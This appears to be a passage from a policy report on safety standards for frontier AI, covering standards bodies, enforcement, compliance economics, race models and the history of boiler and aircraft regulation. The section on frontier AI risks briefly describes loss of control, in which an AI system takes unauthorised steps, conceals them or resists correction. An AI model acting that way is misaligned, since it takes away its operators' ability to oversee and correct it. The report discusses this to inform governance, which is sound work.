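# Safety standards as a safeguard against advanced AI risk, and their precedents in other technologies

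## What safety standards are and how they are made and enforced

A safety standard is an agreed written specification of how a product must perform, or how an organisation must work, to make harm less likely or less severe. Standards exist for boilers, aircraft, medical equipment, food and computer networks. Private organisations called standards bodies write many of them, and compliance is voluntary unless a law, contract or court requires it.

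Researchers have also proposed safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that existing international standards bodies could spread safe practices among AI laboratories worldwide. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung later urged AI safety researchers to turn their best practices into standards early enough for lawmakers to use them. The idea draws on a long record in other industries, and its merits depend on what those earlier standards required and why firms obeyed them.

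### Kinds of standard

The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively* defines standards as codified solutions for repeated use that several parties recognise. Rules of thumb fall outside this definition because nobody has codified them. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, also exclude the broad AI principles, such as fairness and accountability, that have multiplied over the past decade, because they give developers little guidance on what to build or do.

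O'Keefe and colleagues suspect that most standards serve purposes other than safety. Compatibility standards make separately built things work together, as a common rail gauge lets one company's trains run on another's track. Measurement standards provide a common way to measure things. Quality standards, which the World Bank says include safety standards, set the level a product has to reach.

Cihon separates standards by who gains from compliance. A telephone maker wants to follow the common protocol because a phone that can call only phones of the same model is nearly worthless, so nobody has to enforce the standard. A factory saves money by ignoring a pollution standard while its neighbours bear the harm, so someone outside the firm has to reward compliance or punish violations. Safety standards mostly resemble pollution standards, at least where accidents harm people other than the maker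 and its customers.

A committee can write a safety standard as a design standard, which prescribes how a product is built, or as a performance standard, which sets a required result and leaves the construction to the maker. The British standard for household plugs is a design standard that requires a fuse inside the plug and insulating sleeves on two of its pins. The American rules for bicycle helmets set a performance standard. A laboratory straps the helmet to a metal head, drops it onto an anvil and measures how sharply the head stops. The maker can use any foam and any shape as long as the peak deceleration stays below 300 times the acceleration of gravity.

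A process standard governs how an organisation works. Food hygiene rules of this type require a restaurant to identify where its food could become unsafe, set limits (such as a maximum refrigerator temperature), record readings and act when a reading is outside the limits. An inspector can confirm that the restaurant keeps these records without learning whether a particular meal is safe. Mueller and Yoo call such rules management standards.

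Safety standards also differ in whether they act before or after a failure. A strength requirement for a boiler's shell is preventive because it lowers the chance that the shell gives way. A requirement for a relief valve is mitigative because the valve opens after the operator has lost control of the pressure and limits what happens next. The labels depend on what counts as the failure, since a relief valve also prevents explosions. For an AI developer, a test that a model must pass before release is preventive, and a procedure for shutting down a misbehaving model is mitigative.

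### From working practice to published text

O'Keefe and colleagues describe how safety standards usually develop in the United States. Safety experts in an industry, who are in loose contact, converge on practices that seem to work. A private standards body turns some of these practices into a standard through a formal procedure with open participation and a right of appeal. Regulators may later write the standard into law.

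The formal part is easiest to follow at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Both are federations of national standards bodies. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* gives a membership of 172 and a catalogue of more than 25,700 standards and related documents. ISO/IEC (2026) now run their projects under one common set of rules, which prescribe roughly these steps:

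1. A national body, or another party with the right to do so, proposes a project. The national bodies active in the relevant committee vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them (the number depends on the committee's size) must promise experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. They sit, in ISO's account, as independent experts and not as delegates of their countries.
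3. The committee's members comment on the draft for at least eight weeks. The committee has to answer every comment, and it goes on revising the text until its chair judges that the members have reached consensus.
4. All national bodies, including those that took no part in the drafting, vote for 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments.
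5. If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, a final draft normally goes out for a further six-week vote with the same thresholds. Publication follows.

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they may still go ahead, and the objector may then appeal.

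A standard's text stays fixed for a time after publication. The committee already accepts no technical changes during the final ballot and keeps new comments for the next review. ISO has traditionally reviewed its standards at least every five years. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard, and a revision must go through drafting and voting again. Other standards bodies differ in detail, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same broad sequence of six stages in all of them.

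The default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing the standard. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, though they may grant one extension of up to a year. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* used ISO's records to calculate the average time to develop and publish standards begun in 2015 or later. It ranged from 2.0 years in food and agriculture to 3.2 years in security, safety and risk, the slowest sector. Information technology standards took an average of 2.3 years.

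These averages cover only published standards, not abandoned projects, and the security and safety sector comprises only five committees with about a dozen standards each. The number of participating countries explains little of the eleven-month gap between security and safety committees and information technology committees. In the World Bank's analysis, each additional country was associated with about three additional days. Security and safety committees have about seven more countries, which would account for about three weeks of the gap. A committee that needs to publish something sooner may issue a Technical Specification, an intermediate document, while it works towards agreement on the full standard.

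Most members of these committees come from industry. The World Bank puts the share at 69 percent in ISO's information technology sector and 66 percent in security, safety and risk. Competitors who meet to agree on how to make their products risk antitrust liability, and Congress has reduced that risk only in part. Under section 4302 of Title 15 of the US Code, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, a court must weigh the actual effects of a standards body's drafting work on competition and may not condemn the work automatically. A related provision spares a body that has notified the antitrust authorities from the usual triple damages, but not the companies on its committees. These protections do not cover exchanging price information or dividing up markets. They apply only to bodies with open and balanced procedures, so a private meeting of AI companies would not qualify.

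### How a voluntary text acquires force

American agencies often make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets out how agencies should do this. Agencies can still write their own standards, as O'Keefe and colleagues note.

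When an agency incorporates a standard into a regulation, only the edition it names becomes binding. If the standards body later revises the standard, the old edition stays binding until the agency amends the regulation, which may take years. Access is a smaller problem. Standards often cost hundreds of dollars each, although anyone can view those incorporated into US regulations for free.

In the European Union the order is usually the reverse. Legislators first pass a law that sets general requirements, and the European Commission then asks the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited the resulting harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that it satisfies the law. The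 CE mark, which many products need for sale in the European market, is the maker's claim that the product meets such legal requirements, and national regulators can punish a false claim.

Courts can also enforce standards through negligence suits, in which the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers use published standards as evidence of what reasonable care required, so a defendant who ignored a well-known standard is harder to defend. Following the standard helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win, because a whole industry can be careless. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court found a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though tug owners in general had not yet adopted them.

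Insurers and buyers can also enforce standards. An insurer may refuse to cover a firm that does not meet a standard, or charge it more. A government department or company may write the standard into a purchase contract, and a supplier that falls short then breaches the contract even if no statute mentions the standard. States can write standards into treaties too. Cihon points out that the Safety of Life at Sea Convention, which governs merchant ships, refers to ISO product standards.

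A regulation applies to every firm within its scope, but an insurer or a customer has leverage only over a firm that wants its insurance or its business. A developer rich enough to cover its own losses can go without insurance, and one with many eager buyers can turn down a demanding customer.

### Who checks, and who pays

Checking whether firms meet a standard is called conformity assessment. It may consist only of the firm's own declaration, which is cheap and common. Cihon notes that this leaves the firm open to later enforcement if a regulator looks into the claim. At the other end of the range, an outside body tests the product, inspects the plant or audits the organisation, and issues a certificate. The method depends on the type of standard: a laboratory can test a helmet by dropping it, but an auditor checking a process standard mostly reads records and interviews staff. Separate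 certification bodies issue certificates for ISO standards, as ISO itself does not.

Accreditation bodies check that laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial, using written standards such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, while the United States has several. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) treats testing, inspection, certification, accreditation and the science of measurement as one system, on which it holds that both voluntary and mandatory standards depend. This dependence is a practical constraint for a new technology, because a committee can publish a test method before any laboratory can perform it, let alone before an accreditor knows how to judge the laboratory.

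The firm under audit usually chooses and pays its certifier. Cihon reports that certification to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, can cost upwards of $100,000 per facility. A certifier that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, which accreditation counteracts but doesn't remove. Alternatively, a regulator can send its own inspectors, a customer or insurer can commission the audit, or a central fund can collect the fees and assign the auditors.

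### The risks from frontier AI

People who want safety standards for frontier AI worry mainly about two dangers. The first is misuse, in which someone could use a capable model to get expert help with a biological or chemical weapon, or to find software flaws and break into computer systems, with more skill or on a larger scale than they could manage alone. The second is loss of control, in which a system with a task and access to tools takes steps its operators did not authorise, conceals them or resists correction.

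Misuse and loss of control call for different specifications. To guard against misuse, a committee might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to protect the model from theft. To guard against loss of control, it might limit a system's permissions and require monitoring and a shutdown procedure that works when an operator needs it. In both cases, many of the possible victims have no dealings with the developer, so, like the factory's neighbours, they cannot protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere.

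## Theory: when a standard should make a dangerous technology safer

A standard makes a technology safer only if it changes how people behave. Economists and AI governance researchers have described several ways a standard could do this, each of which depends on conditions that hold only in some industries.

### How a standard could change behaviour

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why a market can lose its good products when buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a safe appliance and $60 for an unsafe one, and half the appliances on sale are safe. A safe appliance costs $85 to make and an unsafe one $50. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer about $80, the average value. At that price the maker of the safe appliance loses $5 on every sale and stops making it. Buyers realise that only unsafe appliances remain, and the price falls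 to $60. A certificate that buyers trusted would let the maker of the safe appliance charge $100 and stay in business, as long as it added no more than $15 to the cost of each appliance.

This reasoning applies less well to products that harm strangers than to those that harm their owners, such as a toaster that might electrocute the person who bought it. A company that buys access to an AI model will pay for reliable answers, but it has little reason to pay extra to prevent other customers from using the same model to plan an attack.

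For harms of that kind, a standard has to let rivals jointly take a precaution that none would take alone. Cihon describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by ignoring the standard whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all followed it. An institution can change the incentives by punishing firms that cheat and by giving only compliant firms a benefit, such as a certificate that customers value. Firms sometimes ask for such an arrangement themselves. After the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, the manufacturer DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same rules.

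A standard can also help firms that already want to be careful but don't know how. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a published method saves each newcomer the trial and error of inventing its own, and that specialists who learn the method at one company can take it to the next. Such standards can spread widely without enforcement. By 2017, according to Cihon, certifiers had issued nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries for ISO's information security standard, though that figure doesn't measure how many break-ins the standard prevented.

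Finally, lawmakers may use a voluntary standard as the draft of a law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that reforming the existing standards bodies, or founding a new one, would take several years, so they want this work to begin before researchers have solved the technical problems. Trade law could then spread the standard to other countries, because members of the World Trade Organization that regulate a product must use the relevant international standard where it is effective and appropriate. Cihon notes that this rule covers products and the way firms make them, but not basic research.

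### When compliance pays

Whether a firm follows a standard that costs it money depends on a simple comparison. Let c be what the firm saves by skipping a precaution, p the probability that an auditor catches it, and F what it then loses in fines, contracts and reputation. A firm that cares only about money complies when

pF ≥ c.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) bases its analysis of regulation on expected penalties, which a regulator can raise by catching more offenders or by punishing them more harshly.

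Suppose testing a new model for dangerous capabilities would cost an AI developer $10 million. If the developer skipped the tests, an auditor would find out with probability 0.25, in which case the developer would lose $60 million. The expected loss from skipping the tests is $15 million, which is more than the tests cost, so the developer runs them.

If a competitor is close behind the firm, the month spent on tests also gives up a lead worth $30 million. Skipping the tests now saves $40 million in total, so an expected loss of $15 million no longer deters the firm. To restore compliance, the penalty would have to rise to $160 million, or the auditor would have to catch two omissions in three, even though the tests and the danger are unchanged. F is also limited because a firm cannot lose more than it owns, and a firm that expects to fail if it comes second has little left to lose to a fine.

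Inaccurate auditors weaken the incentive to comply even without a race. With c back at $10 million, an auditor who catches one omission in eight creates an expected penalty of only $7.5 million. False alarms also weaken the incentive, because if the auditor wrongly fails a compliant firm with probability q, complying lowers the risk of punishment only from p to q. The condition for compliance becomes (p − q)F ≥ c. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.10, complying saves the developer $9 million in expected penalties but costs $10 million. If the auditor fails compliant and noncompliant firms equally often, even a very large penalty gives firms no reason to comply.

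A rival outside the scheme can make membership cost more than it is worth. Suppose two developers belong to a voluntary scheme, and membership is worth $15 million to each through customers' trust and cheaper insurance. Each expects the other to follow if it leaves, so leaving would gain it no lasting lead and would save only the $10 million cost of testing. Both therefore stay. If the second developer had never joined, the remaining member would pay for the tests and also fall a month behind. Membership would then cost it $40 million in total, more than the $15 million benefit, so it would leave. A law could keep the remaining member in the scheme, but it would not apply to a competitor in a country without such a law.

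### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could erode precautions. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

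Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1 (full precautions). If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is complete (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40 percent.

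Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their race model, additional teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, so in this model it would be safer for a standard to reveal laboratories' precautions than their progress. Cihon suggests that laboratories could commit openly to particular standards, which would tell rivals something about their practices without publishing everything.

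The model does not include standards, but one can easily be added. If a standard holds both teams to full precautions, it lowers both scores by the same amount, so the leader still wins and the chance of disaster is zero. If it binds only the leader, the outcome depends on which teams remain outside it. With complete enmity, a single outsider 0.3 behind the leader can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30 percent, lower than it would be without the standard. But if there are two outsiders, both 0.3 behind, they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. Without the standard, the leader would have won, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

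A standard that only the most careful developer follows can therefore reduce the danger or add to it. The model's exact percentages deserve little weight, because it assumes a single prize, a single winner and no accidents along the way that might scare the teams into being more careful. But its conclusion that coverage matters doesn't depend on those percentages.

### The case for private standards

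Cihon notes that international standards bodies already exist and that governments and companies already know how to adopt their standards. He argues that a shared standard could give competing laboratories and states some reason to trust each other, but he expects only partial results. His example is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017 and had not solved the larger environmental problems. He also thinks that market forces will not produce standards for fundamental research, because such research has no customers to ask for a certificate.

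Mueller and Yoo go further and want private standards to be the main means of governing AI, with government punishing false claims of compliance, policing collusion and standing ready to intervene. They accept that this arrangement has faults but argue that it should be compared with regulation as it actually works, and they find standards better in architecture, expertise, agility and scale.

Mueller and Yoo use "architecture" to mean that many groups can try different approaches at once and let users choose, whereas a regulator's mistake binds everybody. Wi-Fi, for example, beat Bluetooth for connecting home devices to a network because it was faster and had a longer range. The example also shows the weakness of the argument, because people who chose Wi-Fi got a better connection for themselves, whereas a developer that chooses the strictest safety standard pays more and most of the benefit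 goes to strangers. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards will impose costs without any immediate gain, and they look to outside pressure to get firms to adopt them. O'Keefe and colleagues, who also favour standards, list as one drawback that standards favour uniformity over experimentation.

The argument from expertise is more convincing. Mueller and Yoo report that private employers pay new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year, which government agencies can hardly match, and that developers are the first to see how their systems fail. These are good reasons to have developers' staff help draft the technical text, but not to let them decide how strict it should be.

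On agility, Mueller and Yoo recall that European officials spent over a year drafting an AI law for systems with a single purpose before ChatGPT forced a rewrite. But an ISO committee can also take three years over a standard, and they admit that standards bodies reproduce many of government's delays to appear legitimate. Setting a standard early can also fail. In the 1980s ISO planned an elaborate architecture for computer networks before anyone had shown that it worked. Many governments backed it, but it lost to the simpler internet protocols, which engineers already had working. Safety researchers who want early standards for AI have to weigh the risk of a similar failure against the harm that might occur while they wait.

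A private standard can apply across borders without a treaty. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that this matters less for AI than for the internet, because an AI system works in one country even when developers elsewhere follow other rules. A single standard would still save multinational companies money.

### Objections and replies

Critics of private standards fear that large companies will write them to suit themselves. These companies employ full-time standards staff, while a charity may struggle to send anyone to the meetings. Mueller and Yoo note that, under the usual definition of consensus, a committee in which civil society groups make up 15 percent of the participants could approve a text that most of those groups oppose, if nearly everyone else agreed and the committee had made a genuine effort to meet the groups' objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants.

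They also reply that companies dominate regulators too, and that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things. The comparison with regulators is fair, but the point about rival interests is weaker for frontier safety, because a rule that delays the release of new models also costs chip makers and cloud providers money. Capture can also work in the opposite direction, when incumbents make a standard too expensive for small rivals to meet. That would harm competition, though in the race model having fewer teams can reduce the danger.

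A voluntary scheme that checks nothing may attract careless firms, because its badge is easy to get and worth most to firms with something to hide. Economists call this adverse selection, and researchers have tested the idea on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm may adopt a voluntary management programme merely as public relations when nobody makes it carry out its plans. In theory, auditing members and expelling those that fail solves the problem, because the badge then costs careless firms more than careful ones. But strict entry rules may drive firms to a more lenient scheme. Mueller and Yoo expect an angry public to punish companies that choose a weak standard over a demanding one. To do so, the public would have to tell the two standards apart, and Akerlof's buyers had the same difficulty judging the product.

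Standards might also take the place of law. A company can point to its voluntary commitments and tell legislators that they need not act. Mueller and Yoo consider the threat of legislation useful because firms will adopt stricter standards to avoid something worse. But a firm then has reason to do only enough to keep the law away, and it can relax once the threat has gone. Mueller and Yoo cite the second Trump administration's hostility to regulatory agencies as a reason to prefer an arrangement that needs few officials, but that hostility also makes the threat of legislation less credible. They also rely on negligence suits, but an injured person must be able to trace the harm to a developer and win damages that the developer can pay. O'Keefe and colleagues make the better argument that a standard can prepare the way for a law by giving legislators something precise to adopt. Theory alone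 cannot settle whether a standard will prepare for law or postpone it, because that depends on politics.

Private committees also make decisions that the public might expect its representatives to make. Designing a test for bias, for instance, involves deciding how much discrimination is acceptable. At ISO and IEC, consumer groups can apply for liaison status but have limited voting rights. Mueller and Yoo propose open procedures and public money for groups that cannot afford to take part. It would be cleaner for the legislature to decide how much risk is tolerable and for the committee to work out how to measure it, but that is difficult when nobody can say what level of risk a given test result implies.

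In a comment on the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon wrote that standards have difficulty influencing the most advanced developers. Standards usually spread the leaders' existing practices to everyone else, which raises the minimum level of safety. This limit matters particularly for frontier AI if the worst dangers come from the most capable models. Standards can still help in two ways. A developer that trails the leader by a year will reach the same capabilities a year later and will then need the leader's safeguards. A standard that merely records a leader's current practice can also stop that leader from abandoning it when a rival draws near. Neither effect helps with a danger that the leader encounters first and has no established practice for handling.

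Another commenter on the same proposal feared that standards would slow the most responsible developers while a developer that didn't care about standards won the race. This happens in the two-outsider case of the race model. The concern is an argument against partial coverage, and it applies equally to a national law.

### Hazards that nobody can yet measure

A performance standard needs a test that tracks the harm. Mueller and Yoo doubt that anyone can reduce the risks of AI to simple numbers, as regulators do with factory emissions. In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, a regulator can set a performance standard if it can cheaply measure the harm a firm causes, and can prescribe a design if firms work in much the same way and their technology is stable. Where measurement is costly and firms differ or change quickly, they see a strong case for a process standard, because it uses firms' better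 knowledge of their own operations.

Meat processing illustrates the choice. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which reveals little about microbes, and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required plants to follow a process standard much like the hygiene rules for restaurants.

Requiring firms to plan is sometimes enough. A Massachusetts law required users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, without requiring them to act on what they found. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of these saved money. For most hazards, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to have too little reason to plan or to carry out their plans, so the regulator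 has to enforce both.

A standard can backfire if it forces firms to act on what they find but doesn't require them to look. In one example, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study of its operations will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The study is worth up to $100,000 to the firm, which may well pay for it. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to make that change at a cost of $2 million, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to look. An AI developer that must delay a model whenever its own tests reveal a dangerous capability has the same reason to test lightly. The standard therefore has to prescribe the search as well as the response, and someone has to be able to judge whether the search was thorough. In 2002, government auditors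 found that American meat inspectors often lacked the expertise to judge the plans they reviewed.

Process standards are similarly hard to word. The Massachusetts rules required a "good faith and reasonable effort", which inspectors can hardly enforce consistently. A long list of required steps is easier to check but removes the flexibility that made a process standard attractive.

Coglianese and Lazer assume that the firm understands its hazards better than the regulator does. If neither the developer nor the regulator can measure the hazard, the developer's advantage shrinks. A process standard can still require the developer to look for problems, record what it finds and share the results, which may lead to better tests.

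### What the evidence can check

Other industries provide a test of these arguments. If the compliance inequality describes firms correctly, standards should reduce harm most where outsiders inspect firms and penalties for noncompliance are large. Schemes with neither inspection nor penalties should leave their members no safer than other firms, and may attract less safe firms. Auditors whose income does not depend on the firms they audit should report more violations, and those firms should then improve. Standards should also work better for frequent, visible accidents that hurt customers than for rare accidents that hurt strangers, because buyers and insurers add to the penalty for the first kind.

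We would also expect firms to cut more corners when a rival is close, and a standard that covers only some firms to push business towards the others. If voluntary standards depend on the threat of law, they should tighten when legislators are angry and loosen afterwards. If Cihon is right about the vanguard, the firms that were behind should improve much more than the leaders. Evidence that a process standard works has to show fewer injuries or less contamination, because a firm can produce better records without becoming safer.

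## Case histories from engineering: steam boilers, aircraft and nuclear power

A case history can show how a standard changed what people did and whether safety improved before or after the rule, but it can't show how many accidents the standard prevented, because better materials, better-trained operators and other laws usually arrived in the same years. Boilers, aircraft and reactors are still good cases to study because investigators have often worked out why a particular machine failed and what the people responsible for checking it had missed.

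### Steam boilers

A boiler holds water under pressure, well above its normal boiling point. If the shell tears, much of the water turns to steam at once, and the boiler can fly hundreds of feet. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate that explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. They studied explosions on the Mississippi and the other western rivers, most of which happened at or near a dock. The pump that supplied the boiler with water ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fire going to save time. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

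Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws had almost no effect because they covered only travel within each state. Congress passed the first federal safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people. It required boiler inspections every six months and barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers from serving as an inspector. But the law did not specify what inspectors should check, and their only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

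A second law, in 1852, made the government pay for inspections and set out the inspectors' duties. Inspectors tested each passenger boat's boilers once a year by filling them with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level, to expose weak boilers before they carried steam. They could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Owners had to provide enough feed water and fit safety valves, one of them in a locked case to prevent tampering. These requirements were mainly meant to prevent accidents. Boats also had to carry life-saving and fire-fighting equipment to limit the harm if an accident happened.

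Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, and deaths from 238 to 10. Deaths rose again to about 114 in 1854, but traffic was growing too. From 1853 to 1860, deaths per mile travelled by passengers and crew averaged about a quarter of the rate in the five years up to 1852.

Even before the second law, however, explosions per mile of river travel had fallen by about four-fifths since the late 1820s. Langlois and colleagues projected this trend forward and found that explosions were 77 percent below it in 1853 and 42 percent below it in 1860. They found no detectable effect of the 1838 law. The difference between the two laws fits the prediction that inspection works better when the inspected firm does not pay for it, but the second law also introduced the pressure test, which Langlois and colleagues particularly credit.

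Langlois and colleagues also describe technical changes that could explain part of the improvement. In the years just before 1852, many owners installed a "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads came into use at about the same time. In 1849 the Patent Office issued 10,000 copies of a report on the causes of explosions, drawing on government-funded experiments from the 1830s. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved safety more than the inspections did. They found no sudden improvement when they tested for one in 1848 or 1850 instead of 1852, which supports the view that the law had an effect. But with only 36 yearly observations, they could not fully separate the law's effect from that of the pumps and gauges that spread in the same few years.

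Federal inspectors did not check factory boilers. An 1869 Scientific American article, *Boiler Explosions*, complained that there were hundreds of boilers on land for each one on water and that what supervision they had was almost worthless. Insurers filled part of the gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together, so it lost money if a boiler it had passed blew up. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of such insurance in America, put the cost of inspection at about half of premium income. It also reproduced a count of nearly 1.7 million defects that inspectors had found in ten years, about 184,000 of them dangerous.

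Fitch believed that inspection reduced insurers' losses over time. But he did not compare insured boilers with similar uninsured ones, and owners who bought inspections may already have been more careful. His account also shows that a voluntary scheme can leave dangerous boilers uncovered. Railroads left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured despite a very bad accident record. That record seemed to improve only after a federal commission took control of the boilers' design and inspection.

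Even a well-motivated inspector could miss a fatal defect. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and the ruins caught fire, killing 58 people. Hartford's inspector had examined the boiler twelve weeks earlier and found nothing wrong. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in the insurer's magazine, *The Locomotive*, gives the likely cause as a crack where two riveted plates overlapped. Such a crack starts between the plates and stays invisible until it breaks through. Hartford had an interest in calling the defect undetectable, but two state inspectors and three insurance inspectors agreed at the inquest that no known test could find it. The district attorney blamed whoever had devised that type of boiler.

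Preventing another such explosion therefore required a rule about how to build boilers. Massachusetts adopted a short set of rules on matters such as pressure limits and rivets. In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional association, published its first Boiler Code, a preventive standard for boiler construction and pressure. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers opposed the pressure limits and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements. The code appeared nine years after the Brockton explosion and almost a century after the first deaths in the steamboat count.

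States gradually wrote the code into law. Their inspectors formed the National Board, which one of its early leaders described as the code's enforcement body. The Board wanted "one code, one inspector, and one stamp" across the country, so that a boiler approved in one state would be accepted in another. Manufacturers that complied therefore avoided a penalty and could also sell in more states.

Boiler explosions killed 259 people in the United States in 1880, in 170 explosions, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. National Board reports, summarised in ACHR News' *Report Cites Causes of Boiler Accidents*, give 9 deaths for 1998 and 21 for 1999. ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002) gives 14 for 2000 and 12 for 2001. These later counts also include other pressure vessels, such as tanks, and the population was more than five times larger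 than in 1880, so the raw numbers understate the decline.

The code does not account for all of the decline over 120 years. Steel became stronger and more uniform, welding replaced riveted seams, and automatic controls took over work that stokers had done by eye. Factories also switched from steam engines to electric motors, which left fewer people working beside high-pressure boilers. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* attributes 83 percent of more than 23,000 accidents in one decade to human oversight or lack of knowledge, including low water and poor maintenance. We would expect such mistakes to dominate the remaining accidents if the code had made boilers themselves much safer, but we would expect the same if better steel had done so.

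The code also gave the volunteers who interpreted it power over other firms. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), 46 states had adopted the code. The case concerned devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, a market that McDonnell & Miller had dominated for decades. In 1971 a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that bubbling water would not trigger it unnecessarily.

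John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft an inquiry asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME staff forwarded the inquiry to Hardin, who wrote the answer. His answer implied that such a device was unsafe, and an ASME employee sent it out on the society's stationery without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code. ASME later issued a partial correction, but customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold almost all its assets for salvage.

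The code required only that the fuel be cut off by the time the water fell to a certain level. A device with a time delay could comply if its sensor sat high enough. In his letter, Hardin therefore turned a performance requirement into an objection to a competing design, with no gain in safety. He was an executive of Hartford Steam Boiler, whose controlling owner bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. An insurer has good reason to want safe boilers, but its staff may still favor one manufacturer over another.

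The court held ASME liable under antitrust law even though the society had neither authorised the scheme nor profited from it. The majority reasoned that only ASME could supervise the people who spoke in its name. Three dissenting judges worried that large damages would discourage useful work by volunteers, who answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions about the boiler code each year. ASME responded by publishing its interpretations, which let competitors and other engineers challenge bad ones.

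### Aircraft

In 1908 a crash during a demonstration flight killed Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in a powered aeroplane. The United States passed its first general aviation safety law in 1926, giving the federal government authority to license pilots and certify aircraft. Manufacturers supported the law because they doubted the public would buy tickets without some official assurance of safety.

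Today a manufacturer must obtain a type certificate before it can sell a new airliner. It first agrees with the regulator (in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) on which rules apply to the design. It then uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets them. The regulator separately approves the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers.

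Many aircraft safety rules are preventive performance standards. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could do so must be extremely improbable. Under FAA guidance, that means about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Other rules are mitigative. For example, the manufacturer of a large airliner must show that everyone can leave a full cabin within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.

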